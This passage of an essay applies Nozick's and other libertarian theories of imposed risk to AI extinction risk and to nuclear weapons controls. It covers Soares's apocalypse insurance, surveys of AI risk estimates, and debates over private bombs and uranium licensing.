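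Nozick foresaw cases like this, in which each act is too safe to worry anybody but all of them together are frightening. His argument from fear supports acting against the group but gives no reason to single out any one company, because removing one lowers the total risk only from 0.995% to 0.994%. He also thought it needlessly strict to ban all the acts, since people could tolerate some of them. If the public would accept a total risk of 1 in 1,000, about 100 of the companies could continue, and somebody would have to choose which ones.

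The choice of which risky activities to allow would depend on how valuable each one is. Nozick compares mining and running trains with a game of Russian roulette forced on passersby, played with a gun that has so many chambers that the game is no more dangerous than the trains. People allow the trains and forbid the game because the game is not worth the risk. A society without a government has no body entitled to make that judgment. A minimal state could make it, but ranking companies by the worth of what they produce goes far beyond its role of protecting people from force, theft and fraud.

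The expected-harm rule assesses each company separately. If a life is valued at $7 million, each company imposes $70 of expected harm on every person alive. The example of the stolen penny refutes the rule as a general theory, but it does not justify what the companies do. The rule would permit their conduct only if its cutoff were above $70, and that cutoff would also let a thief take a $50 coat. However, because the rule measures harm to one person at a time, it treats a risk to everybody as no worse for each victim than the same risk to one hermit. It also leaves out people not yet born, whose rights philosophers dispute.

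No company that caused extinction could be made to compensate its victims, because nobody would be left to sue, as Levine (2025) notes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*. For ordinary deaths, Nozick proposed a partial remedy in which a risk-taker would have to pay the victim's estate, and people could sell their claims to that payment before they died. Firms would buy these claims in bulk for a little less than their expected value, so everyone at risk would get some money in advance. This might work for an AI-designed disease that killed one person in a hundred. If the risk were extinction, the claims would be worthless because the firms' owners would die too.

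Requiring payment to everyone exposed would cover every company, and nobody would have to decide which of them should stop. Each would owe $70 to each of 8 billion people, or $560 billion. A company that halved its risk would owe half as much. Nozick considered this the fairest of the three policies but feared that measuring every risk and collecting every payment would cost too much.

Nozick also discussed a cheaper scheme from the legal philosopher Charles Fried. People would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because each gains the freedom to drive and build in return for putting up with others doing the same. Nozick objected that a child who dies from such a risk never gets the benefit. Extinction risk from AI fits the scheme far worse. A farmer who accepts the danger from 1,000 AI companies gets no comparable freedom in return, because he has no plans to impose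 such a risk himself.

Each company will probably also train more than one system. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that anybody who keeps taking small risks of total ruin is eventually certain to be ruined. If the 1,000 companies repeated their gamble every year, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after about 70 years. The paper concludes that people should treat any real risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. That is too strong, because the total risk could stay small forever if companies made each generation of systems much safer than the last. But because repeated risks add up, a state cannot judge each training run as though it were the only one.

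### Paying for the apocalypse in advance

In November 2023, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a version of paying everyone exposed to a risk. He called it apocalypse insurance and presented it as something a strict libertarian could accept. If a neighbor's factory spreads lead dust, many libertarians would make the owner pay for the damage. If the owner might do more damage than he could pay for, he should carry liability insurance. Otherwise he keeps the profits while his neighbors bear the losses, which Soares regards as a form of theft.

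Ordinary insurance would not restrain an AI company, since an insurer that never expects to pay an extinction claim would sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares therefore wants the company to pay everyone it endangers before anything happens, as the price of being allowed to endanger them. The sums grow quickly with the risk:

| Chance of extinction | Payment per person | Total for 8 billion people |
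|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $7 | $56 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $70 | $560 billion |
| 1% | $70,000 | $560 trillion |

The richest companies might be able to pay the smallest total. The largest is about five times the world's annual output, so at a 1% risk the requirement to pay has the effect of a ban.

These totals are probably too low. They include only full compensation, and Nozick thought fairness might require the higher price people could have bargained for. The price of a life may also rise with the danger. Someone who accepts $70 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death might not accept $3.5 million for an even chance. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which asks how a court should treat a lawsuit to stop a particle collider that might destroy the Earth, discusses the possibility that people would demand an infinite sum to face an even chance of death. It rejects the conclusion that a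 life is therefore worth less when the danger is small. It argues that a person killed by an unlikely accident is just as dead, and that the probability measures only how little anyone knew beforehand. On that argument, the $7 million figure describes how people behave when they face small risks and does not measure what they lose when they die.

Some readers who replied to Soares objected to the word "insurance", since a payment made whether or not the disaster happens is really a fee. A deeper objection was that Soares describes the payment as a trade, but a trade needs two willing parties. One reader said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million now, but would refuse at any price if he already had $50 million. Since the company must satisfy everybody at once, a single rich person could block the scheme. If the company may pay people who refuse, the scheme is a forced sale,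 and somebody has to set the price. Warren makes the same complaint about compensation in Nozick's theory, which needs a just price that no market has produced, and libertarians rarely believe in such prices.

Another reader calculated the payment for a 0.38% risk before 2100, a figure he attributed to superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Valuing the world at 20 years of its output, he arrived at about $100 billion a year from the AI companies together. He found the method suspicious because, by the same arithmetic, anyone whose actions had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. He also saw a loophole in Soares's proposal to let companies pay with part of the wealth that their AI might create. A company that had planned to keep 10% of the universe could keep 9% instead, declare the debt settled, and carry on as before. Rules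 that closed this loophole might forbid a project with a 0.38% chance of disaster and a 99% chance of permanent utopia.

Whether that last result is an objection depends on the theory. Someone who wants the best outcome for humanity would see it as a disaster. For Nozick, benefits to other people do not entitle a company to risk someone's life, so a libertarian like him might accept the result, at least for people who do not want the utopia on those terms.

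The objection closest to libertarian tradition was that the harm is too remote. One reader quoted Rothbard, who wrote in *The Ethics of Liberty* that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may use force against it, and that a looser standard would excuse all kinds of tyranny. Others worried that anybody who wants to restrict someone's liberty can invent an external cost. For example, a preacher could demand payment from gay couples because God might send a hurricane. A defender of Soares replied that courts exist to settle such disagreements about cause and effect, and that a polluter who admits the harm but refuses to pay is a different matter. But most AI companies do not admit that they are likely to kill everyone, so their dispute with Soares is also about cause and effect.

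Soares did not defend the scheme as a practical policy. He thinks the world lacks the means to organize such payments, and he favors a state-enforced worldwide halt to AI development.

### Estimates from zero to certainty

Paying people for being exposed to a risk, unlike simply banning the activity, requires an estimate of how likely the harm is. AI has never caused an extinction, so researchers can't calculate that probability from past cases and mostly ask people for their opinions.

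The largest surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group used four versions of the question to check that the wording was not producing the result. The median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other.

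Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links concern about apocalyptic AI scenarios to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Its critics say that speculation about the future distracts from the discrimination and loss of privacy that AI already causes. They may be right about priorities, but a state that addresses discrimination may still need to know how likely extinction is.

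More recent figures are mostly higher, and they depend heavily on who answers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers working on existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a Harvard event averaged 50.5% beforehand. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this audience and the 2023 researchers partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event probably worry more than most. The event's question also specified "unimpeded" AI development, people chose among ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced in the meantime.

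*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence because they learned from much of the same text, which probably included the human estimates, so their answers are far from independent.

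Named experts disagree openly about how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. These numbers are hard to compare because some people mean extinction and others include any permanent loss of human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a probability means little without its time span and assumptions.

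The distinction between extinction and disempowerment matters more for a theory of rights than for a general warning, because people who lose political power to machines but survive could still receive compensation. A survey that combines the two outcomes cannot give the probability that Nozick or Soares would need.

Suppose one of the 1,000 companies has a careful argument that its risk is 1 in 100,000. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examined the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, points out that such an argument may itself be wrong. The true risk is at least the chance that the argument is wrong multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in the company's reasoning, and a 5% chance of extinction in that case, the mistake alone contributes a risk of 1 in 20,000, five times what the company claims. A company can therefore support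 a tiny estimate only if it is extremely confident in its reasoning, and that confidence is hard to justify for a new kind of technology.

### Acting when nobody agrees on the odds

Nozick considered a similar dispute in chapter 5, where he asked what people may do about someone who uses an unreliable method to decide whom to punish. No method is perfect, and people reasonably differ over how many guilty people should go free to spare one innocent. He concluded that people must tolerate methods in the "neighborhood" of their own but may forbid far riskier ones. This works when most opinions lie close together. When estimates of AI risk run from 0% to 100%, a company that one person must tolerate can be one that another may forbid.

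Nozick called the problem acute when each of two groups trusts its own procedure and thinks the other's is very dangerous. They cannot agree on a judge, because each may prefer fighting to accepting a decision against it. A person who is certain that a data center will kill everybody has little reason to accept a court's decision to permit it. Nozick found this dismaying and did not think that a state removed the problem. A state might settle more disputes in practice, but its officials can be wrong about the odds like everyone else.

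Another part of the chapter offers a way to act without settling the odds. Nozick imagines someone taking an object from a thief without knowing that it was stolen. The thief has no right to the object, but the taker still acted wrongly, because for all he knew he was robbing its owner. From cases like this, Nozick draws an "epistemic principle of border crossing", a principle about what people must know before they act. In its strictest form, if an act would violate somebody's rights unless a certain condition held, nobody may do it without knowing that the condition holds. He then weakens it, partly to avoid philosophical doubts about whether anyone knows anything. The weakest version applies only to people who are aware that their act would violate rights unless the condition held. They may not act unless they have ascertained, from "the best feasible position" for doing so, that it holds.

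Suppose someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless some condition holds. Under the weakest version of Nozick's epistemic principle of border crossing, they may not act without ascertaining that it does. Nozick wrote the principle for people who punish others on poor evidence, but it also fits an AI developer. Every developer knows that if a system escapes control and kills people, running it violated their rights. The developer therefore may not run the system before ascertaining that it will stay under control. Doing so is wrong even if the system turns out to be harmless, just as forcing someone to play Russian roulette is wrong even if the gun does not fire.

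A state that applied this principle would only have to show that the developer had not established that the system was safe, which is usually easier than showing that it is dangerous. It would not have to decide whether the risk is 0.38% or 50%. Disagreement among experts would count against the developer, because it is hard to believe that anyone has ascertained safety while well-informed researchers estimate the risk at anywhere from 0% to 100%. Nozick also requires enforcers to ascertain that somebody broke the rule before punishing them, so a citizen who had not examined the developer's evidence would have no right to act on fear alone.

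Nozick also held that people have a right to information showing that a procedure of justice is reliable before anyone uses it on them, and may resist if they do not get it. By the same reasoning, an AI company would owe the public its safety evidence, not just an assurance that it had some.

The principle has two weaknesses. It permits a developer to impose a risk of 1 in 100,000 after studying a system thoroughly, if finding a risk that low counts as having ascertained safety. All 1,000 companies could pass this test and still impose a total risk of 1%. The principle also has no natural limit. Burning down the neighbors' building would violate their rights, and the maker of a new toaster has never completely ruled out that it will start such a fire. Most people would say that the maker has checked enough, but the principle then needs a cutoff for how much evidence of safety is enough.

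A company head who puts the risk at 10% or more cannot defend himself by pointing to disagreement among experts, because by his own estimate he is imposing at least $700,000 of expected harm on each person alive. If the state relied only on such admissions, companies would learn to avoid making estimates or to hire optimists to make them. The epistemic principle would still apply to them, because a developer who avoids finding out how large the risk is has not ascertained it.

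Warren objects that Nozick's dominant firm may stop methods of unproven reliability, which means using force against unknown dangers as well as known ones. He thinks this makes Rothbard's warning about tyranny hard to dismiss, because people lack information about almost everything new. He adds that small changes in the level of acceptable risk and the standard of fair compensation make vast differences to what a theory permits. In his view, rights then become one more item in a calculation of costs and benefits. With AI, for example, raising the assumed risk from one in a million to 1% changes the result from a $56 billion fee to a ban.

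Warren would replace all of this with the ordinary idea of an aggressive action. An armed robber who breaks into a house has begun to attack, and the owner may use force before the robber fires. A group of known robbers who meet for pizza have made a robbery more likely, but they have not attacked anyone. Warren sees this as a difference in kind and does not want to express it as a probability. He accepts that the homeowner may be mistaken about whether the gun is loaded, but argues that this uncertainty does not justify force against people who merely make a crime more likely.

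On this test, training an AI model looks more like the pizza than the robbery, since the company is not attacking anybody. The state would then have no ground to act until a system was out of control, unless the danger was so plain that continuing amounted to an attack. But Warren concedes in a footnote that his idea does not obviously cover drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments". These are the ordinary cases most like a careless AI company, because somebody who means no harm puts strangers in danger. If the police must wait until a drunk driver hits someone, Warren's test fails in a case where most people, including many libertarians, are sure that the police may step in. He also writes that killing a mad scientist to save the world would be acceptable, and he believes that the idea of aggressive action can explain why. If the scientist is an aggressor because he intends to destroy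 the world, the example does not apply to a developer who hopes that everyone will live. If he is an aggressor because of what his machine will do, a developer's good intentions are no defense, and the dispute is again about how likely the machine is to do it.

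## Why do many libertarians accept controls on nuclear weapons?

Many libertarians would forbid a neighbor from keeping an atomic bomb in his basement, even if he had never threatened anybody. This seems to conflict with the view that people may use force only against an attack, since the neighbor has only owned a bomb. Nuclear weapons are therefore a useful case for asking when a state may step in before any harm occurs.

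Libertarians who accept nuclear controls do not all accept the same ones. The phrase covers four policies:

- a ban on private weapons, so that no individual or company may own one
- licenses for materials, so that people may hold plutonium or enriched uranium only with official permission and under inspection
- a state monopoly, under which governments may keep nuclear weapons and nobody else may
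- abolition, which applies to governments too

The current system combines the ban on private nuclear weapons, the licenses and the monopoly. Nine states hold more than 12,000 warheads (Collin 2026, *Is this the age of strategic nuclear piracy*), despite the commitment to disarmament in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

### A weapon that nobody can aim

The best-known libertarian argument against nuclear weapons comes from Rothbard's *War, Peace, and the State* (1963). Rothbard bases his theory of war on a single rule, that nobody may use or threaten violence except against someone who is committing it.

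If Smith steals from Jones, Jones may chase him and use force to stop him, but he may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to catch him. The people in the crowd may resist Jones as they would any other attacker, even though his cause is good. Rothbard writes that such a man is acting on the slogan "Give me liberty or give them death". Rothbard's position is stricter than that of Nozick, who left open whether people may harm innocent shields in self-defense.

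Conservatives often said that nuclear weapons differ from older ones only in degree. Rothbard answered that a difference in degree is very big when it is measured in human lives. He also saw a difference in kind, because an archer or a rifleman can choose to hit only criminals, while a nuclear explosion kills whoever is nearby. He therefore considered it a crime to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, except in the very rare case where everyone in a vast area is a criminal, and he condemned ordinary aerial bombing for the same reason.

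Rothbard aimed this argument mainly at states. Revolutionaries and the government they are fighting live in the same territory, so neither can use nuclear weapons without destroying itself, but two states with separate territories can. He added that the only defense against nuclear weapons is the threat of mutual annihilation, so a state cannot defend anybody as long as these weapons exist. This directly challenges minarchists, whose state exists to provide defense.

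Rothbard called nuclear disarmament the highest political good of the modern world. He wanted people everywhere to press their governments to disarm together, keeping only the weapons that police need. In a later book, quoted in *Murray Rothbard on War and Foreign Policy* (Coyne and Yatsyshina, 2024), he wrote that neither socialism nor libertarianism would matter any more if the world were destroyed. He saw the arms limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union as a "hesitant beginning" and urged libertarians to insist on complete disarmament.

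The argument is strongest against deterrence. A government that deters an enemy promises to kill millions of civilians, who have attacked no one, if their rulers attack. This is a threat in Rothbard's sense even if the government never launches a missile. The argument is weaker against a bomb that nobody uses or threatens to use. Rothbard condemned the very existence of these weapons, but owning something that has no rightful use is different from using it. His reasoning therefore applies more clearly to the US government than to a neighbor who keeps a bomb in his basement as a trophy.

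### Is owning a bomb an attack?

In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control* (2000), the economist Walter Block and the computer scientist Matthew Block agree that owning a gun is not aggression, since a pistol locked in a drawer threatens nobody. They would allow private citizens to own bazookas, tanks and battleships, because the owner can direct their power at attackers. But they hold that merely possessing a weapon violates rights if its harm must spread to innocent people. They describe this as the consensus among libertarians.

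They then argue that the more crowded a place is, the less powerful the weapons people may own there. If 1,000 people lived evenly spaced across Jupiter, each could own an atomic bomb. In the Sahara, someone might own a bomb that produced no fallout. In a city on Earth, nobody may own a nuclear weapon, and in a world as crowded as a phone booth, even pistols would be illegal.

Asteroids are a problem for this theory, as they were for Volokh's. A hydrogen bomb could destroy an asteroid on its way to Earth, so it has a defensive use. Block and Block answer that anybody who wants a bomb for this purpose must also own a rocket that can deliver it. Such rockets cost billions of dollars, which would keep most people from owning bombs. But a rocket that can reach an asteroid can probably also reach a foreign city, so the exemption would go to the owners best able to attack one.

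They also consider a collector who says that his bomb is a work of art. They would let him display the empty casing, but if he insists on the working device, they hold that his neighbors' perception of it counts, not his own. They compare him to an actor rehearsing a part who runs at a stranger, yelling "Kill!" and waving a rubber knife. In their view, the stranger may shoot the actor in self-defense, although there was never any danger.

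Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, reject almost all of this. They first object that crowding has nothing to do with rights. A busy nightclub is nearly as packed as a phone booth, but the owner decides whether guests may bring weapons, and people who dislike the rule can go elsewhere.

Their second objection is that only acts can violate rights, and possession is a relation between a person and a thing, not an act. Acquiring a bomb is an act, but it is not an imminent attack, so nobody may respond to it with force. They compare this to a woman who kills her violent husband while he is asleep. He will very likely beat her again, but in their view she is not defending herself, because he is not attacking her at that moment.

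They also object to letting neighbors' fears decide what counts as a threat. They imagine a woman who is frightened by her neighbor's AR-15 rifle and considers him a potential mass murderer. They argue that if fear justified banning nuclear weapons, it would also justify banning his rifle. They would leave the matter to agreements between property owners, such as the rules of a private housing community or the terms of an insurance policy. Without such an agreement, owning a weapon of any kind would be legal.

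Walter Block replied two years later in *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control* (2023), maintaining that possessing a nuclear weapon is in itself a violation of rights. He argues that the theory always took property into account, because settlers on Jupiter would have estates large enough to contain the blast. He adds that possession can be a crime, as when a man keeps stolen goods or holds a kidnapped person in his basement. He considers a bomb in the middle of a large city a clear and present danger, and an imminent one. As for Karen, he answers that a rifle can be aimed at a criminal, whereas a nuclear weapon affects everyone for dozens of square miles.

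Fegley and Dominiak (2025), in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, answer that the kidnapper acts only when he locks the victim up. If keeping the victim were a continuing act, a kidnapper who died after locking the door would go on kidnapping after his death. They also say that Block needs to prove that the bomb is an imminent threat but only assumes it.

Their argument about property uses an example from Rothbard. An airport built among empty fields acquires a right to make noise, and people who later buy houses nearby cannot complain. Similarly, a settler who displayed a bomb on an empty planet would keep his right to do so when others moved within range of the blast.

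Police may break into a kidnapper's basement while he sleeps, because his victim is still a captive, whatever the law calls his behavior. So people may sometimes use force to end a situation in which nobody is currently acting. But the captive is already suffering a wrong, while the bomb owner's neighbors are so far only at risk. Nozick could not fully answer the question of whether a risk of this kind is itself a wrong, and deciding whether possession counts as an act does not answer it either.

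The airport example is awkward for Fegley and Dominiak. An airport needs to be there before its neighbors because its noise would otherwise wrong them. If a bomb owner's right also depends on being there first, somebody who builds a bomb in an existing city has no such right. About eight billion people already live on Earth, so nearly everyone who builds a bomb here would lack that right too.

The Karen example is a good objection to relying on fear, but Block's argument does not need fear. In 2023 he relied mainly on the physical fact that the bomb's effects cover a whole city. That fact concerns what happens when the bomb explodes, though, and Fegley and Dominiak ask why an unused bomb should be treated differently from an unused rifle. The best answer is that if something goes wrong, the bomb may kill a million people and the rifle only a few. This argument rests on the size of the risk,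 not on whether the weapon can be aimed.

### Bobby's bomb

In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Dissenting View on Guns*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman imagines Bobby, a brilliant scientist who builds a working atomic bomb in his garage and hangs it over the fireplace as a trophy. Bobby believes in nonaggression and has no plans to use it. Freiman says Bobby still isn't permitted to keep the bomb, because the risk to others is too great.

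Libertarians usually defend gun ownership by saying that people need guns to protect themselves, that guns are their property and that an armed public can resist a tyrant. Freiman points out that Bobby can say all of this about his bomb. He could put up a sign warning burglars that he will detonate it, and wait out the explosion in a shelter. He made it from justly acquired materials. It would deter a tyrant at least as well as a handgun. Freiman concludes that if the risk outweighs these arguments in Bobby's case, they cannot settle the debate over guns, which should depend on costs and benefits. He takes no position on whether gun control is justified.

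Freiman's example refutes the view that these rights are unlimited, but it does not show that costs and benefits must replace rights. Rothbard already has a reason to treat the two weapons differently, because Bobby's sign threatens everyone on the street as well as the burglar, whereas a sign about a handgun threatens only the burglar. Nozick also used a theory of rights to try to limit the risks people may impose on each other.

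Mises Wire's *How Property Rights — Properly Understood — Limit the Spread of WMDs* uses Rothbard's principles to answer Freiman, assuming for the sake of argument that the bomb is as risky as Freiman thinks. For Rothbard, every right is a property right, and owning a house does not entitle someone to impose harmful side effects on his neighbors unless he was there first. Bobby may therefore build his bomb only where an accident would reach nobody else, or after buying permission from everyone it might reach. According to the article, this would probably be too expensive for almost anyone. A handgun needs no such permission, because people can store one safely next door to others.

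The article and Fegley and Dominiak both start from property rights and use the same airport example, but they reach opposite conclusions. The article holds that neighbors may refuse exposure to a possible accident, while Fegley and Dominiak hold that such exposure violates no one's rights unless an agreement makes it a violation. A propane tank can also explode and damage the house next door, so the article's rule would require every owner of one to get the neighbors' consent unless it ignored small risks. To ignore small risks, it would need the cutoff that Nozick failed to find.

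### The case for letting nuclear weapons spread

Some libertarians accept no ban at all. Carl Watner, a voluntaryist, rejects the state and favors nonviolent resistance to it. In *From Slingshot to Nukes*, he argues that people own whatever they make from their own materials with their own labor, whether a slingshot or a nuclear bomb. He holds the owner liable for using it responsibly, as with a car. He considers it irrelevant whether anyone can use a nuclear bomb defensively, since people may own things without using them. But liability does little to restrain the owner of a nuclear bomb, who could never pay for the destruction of a city and might well die in it.

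Watner also reports an argument by the newspaper writer Vin Suprynowicz that every American has a right to own nuclear weapons. Suprynowicz reasons that the US government owns nuclear warheads but has only the powers that Americans delegated to it, and that Americans cannot delegate a right they do not have.

The French economist Bertrand Lemennicier goes further in a chapter of Hoppe's *The Myth of National Defense*. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful and wants to accept it "among nations or individuals". In his view, the established nuclear powers are a cartel, like taxi drivers who limit the number of licenses and claim to be protecting their passengers.

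His case rests on a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others will do. Two armed parties, John and Peter, want the same prize, worth V. Each can play Dove, which means backing down if challenged, or Hawk, which means fighting. Two Doves share the prize. If a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the whole prize. Two Hawks fight a nuclear war, and each loses C.

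If John thinks that Peter will play Hawk with probability p, John can expect (1 − p)V − pC from playing Hawk and (1 − p)V/2 from playing Dove. The two are equal when p = V/(2C + V). If the loss from a war is 100 times the value of the prize, this threshold is 1 in 201, so John will play Hawk only if he is more than 99.5% sure that Peter will play Dove. With N armed parties the threshold becomes V/(NC + V), which is 1 in 1,001 for ten parties. Each party therefore becomes more cautious as others acquire the bomb.

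However, more parties might then start a war. Lemennicier estimates how often war would occur by adding up the chances for all the parties, which gives NV/(NC + V). With the same costs, the result is 0.995% for two parties, 0.999% for ten and almost exactly 1% for a hundred. By his own formula, the spread of nuclear weapons beyond two parties makes war very slightly more likely. War is rare in the model because it is so destructive, not because many parties are armed. The model may show that two nuclear powers are safer than one, since a single power can take whatever it wants, but it gives no reason to want a third. A 1% chance of war in each dispute also means about a 63% chance of at least one war over 100 disputes.

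The model also assumes that nobody launches a weapon by mistake. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator had argued that accidental launches become more likely as more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Lemennicier compares their argument to the mistaken warning that competition between airlines would cause more crashes. But airlines learn from crashes, and a civilization might not survive its first nuclear war.

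Lemennicier also cites French gun statistics from 1991, when police made 16,000 arrests for possessing illegal arms and the country had 1,600 homicides, 45% of them with guns. He concludes that people use forbidden weapons only about 0.45% of the time. His figures give 4.5%, although, as he notes, the true rate is lower because the police never catch most owners. A low rate is also less reassuring for nuclear weapons, since a single use could destroy a city.

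Lemennicier expected the cartel to fail and predicted that Japan, Germany, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa would soon have nuclear weapons if they did not already. None of them is among the nine nuclear states that Collin lists. Other libertarians share his confidence in deterrence. Mises Institute's *If America Splits Up, What Happens to the Nukes?* credits deterrence rather than the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the absence of nuclear war among India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Mises Wire's *The Economics of Nuclear Weapons* calls the bomb a cheap and reliable defense for weak countries but acknowledges that it does not prevent every attack. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons.

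Mises Wire's *Nuclear Weapons* nominates Lemennicier's chapter as the stupidest libertarian article ever written. It objects that he considers only two futures, one with a few nuclear states and one with many, and leaves out disarmament. It also accuses him of ignoring Rothbard's distinction between weapons that people can aim and weapons they cannot. Its most important objection is that deterrence is itself a use of nuclear weapons. A robber uses a gun when he points it at a cashier, even if he never fires, and in the same sense governments have used nuclear weapons almost constantly since 1945. The peace that Lemennicier admires therefore consists of threats against millions of innocent people.

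This objection would stand even if Lemennicier were right that more bombs mean fewer wars, because his critic questions whether anyone may threaten innocent people, even to save lives through deterrence. Nozick's example of the rescuer who must not kill one innocent person to save three has the same structure.

Other free-market scholars dispute the evidence for nuclear deterrence. *Nuclear Deterrence Melts Down*, a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, lists instability, flaws in the control of weapons and doubt about cause and effect among the problems with deterrence. Coyne and Yatsyshina also note other possible explanations for the lack of war between major powers since 1945.

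### Which argument supports which control

The writers who condemn nuclear weapons support different policies. A dash in the table means that the writer does not discuss the policy and their argument does not clearly settle it.

| Argument | Ban on private weapons | Licenses for materials | State monopoly | Abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothbard: nobody can aim the weapon | Yes | — | No | Yes |
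| Block and Block: possession is aggression | Yes, on Earth | No | No | Yes, by implication |
| Fegley and Dominiak: possession is not an act | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | — | — |
| Freiman: the risk is too great | Yes | Depends on costs and benefits | Depends on costs and benefits | Depends on costs and benefits |
| Mises Wire's answer to Freiman: an accident would harm neighbors | Yes, unless they consent | — | — | — |
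| Watner: makers own what they make | No | No | No | No |
| Lemennicier: more bombs bring peace | No | No | No | No |

None of the arguments from rights supports a state monopoly on nuclear weapons, the policy that most nuclear-armed governments defend. They rely on the principle, familiar from Nozick, that a government may do only what individuals may do. Rothbard held that no individual may use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and concluded that no government may either. Suprynowicz, by contrast, started from the government's ownership of warheads and concluded that individuals may own them too. Block and Block write in a note that pure libertarianism recognizes no difference between public and private owners of weapons.

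A minarchist who wants the state to keep its warheads could reply that it guards them better than a private owner would. This may be true, but if competence is the reason, a company with equally good guards and procedures would have an equal right to own them. Private contractors already run the Texas plant where the US government assembles its warheads. The minarchist could also argue that disarming before other states do would invite conquest. That is a serious practical worry, and it may justify keeping the weapons until other states agree to give theirs up. But it defends the weapons by their results, as an exception to the rule against threatening innocent people.

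### Uranium for peaceful use

Governments control the materials for nuclear weapons as well as the bombs. A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. That share is about 0.7% in natural uranium, 3% to 5% in the fuel for most power stations, and usually about 90% in weapons. Raising this share, a process called enrichment, takes large and expensive plants, and so does producing plutonium. Obtaining these materials is therefore the main obstacle to building a bomb.

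In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids private persons from making or owning atomic weapons. Companies that want to hold plutonium or enriched uranium need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with narrow exceptions. The commission's strictest security rules begin at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more, or 2 kilograms of plutonium. It regulates ordinary uranium less strictly, exempting unprocessed ore and letting businesses and universities hold up to 1.5 kilograms of uranium powder without applying for a license of their own. The law was much stricter from 1946 to 1964, when the federal government owned all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium and private companies could only use it.

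The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that nobody diverts peaceful material to weapons. The inspections apply to refined uranium in almost any amount, although a country may ask the agency to exempt small stocks, such as one kilogram of plutonium. The agency plans inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. So far only North Korea has left the treaty to become a nuclear-weapon state, according to *Non-Proliferation in an Age of Nuclear Weapons*.

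Rothbard's argument is against weapons that people cannot aim, so it does not apply to uranium in a power station. Block and Block admit that if a nuclear power station blew up, nobody could confine the harm to the guilty. They would still allow such power stations because they are not weapons, and they say the same of aircraft and of laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses.

This distinction is hard to defend on these libertarians' own terms. They forbid the collector's bomb because its harm would spread to innocent people, whatever the collector intends. A virus that escaped from a laboratory would spread much further, so it is unclear why the laboratory's intentions would excuse it.

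Block and Block also oppose controls on the ingredients. They imagine a bomb whose trigger is a mile from the rest of the device, then 100 yards, then a millimeter. If the law forbids the separated bomb, it seems it must also forbid stockpiling copper, zinc and uranium, a result they call "a manifest absurdity". They find no exact solution and rely on the judgment of a reasonable person.

Actual controls avoid most of this absurdity. No agency limits copper ownership to prevent nuclear weapons, because copper is available to everyone and cannot make a nuclear explosion by itself. Physics also provides a non-arbitrary cutoff, which Nozick could not find for risks in general. Nobody can make a bomb from nuclear material below a certain amount and enrichment. But the cutoff shows only where a bomb becomes possible, not how likely anyone is to build one.

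Freiman's approach could justify licenses, because inspections are a small burden compared with the loss of a city and still allow people to run power stations. The rule in Mises Wire's answer to Freiman would apply to a reactor near a town if an accident could spread radiation beyond the owner's land. It might be stricter than licensing, since the owner would need the consent of everyone within range. But the rule covers accidents and leaves open whether an owner who guards his uranium safely loses any rights because a thief might steal it and build a bomb.

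The closest libertarian equivalent to licensing appears in a student essay published by the Mises Institute (2026). The essay defines devices of mass destruction as technologies that cannot distinguish aggressors from bystanders and would foreseeably kill on a mass scale. It includes some software, such as malware that spreads by itself and autonomous systems outside anyone's control. Following a document called the Universal Principles of Liberty, the essay would let people possess or study dangerous technologies only if strong safeguards that others can verify remove any substantial risk.

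This condition resembles what nuclear inspectors check, and like Nozick's epistemic principle, it puts the burden of proof on the owner. Rothbard put the burden on the accuser, holding in a passage that Block and Block quote that everyone is innocent until someone proves an act of aggression beyond a reasonable doubt. A licensing system cannot work on that basis, because the agency does not claim that the applicant has committed any aggression.

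### Three tests

The dispute over nuclear weapons supplies three questions that people can ask about any dangerous technology:

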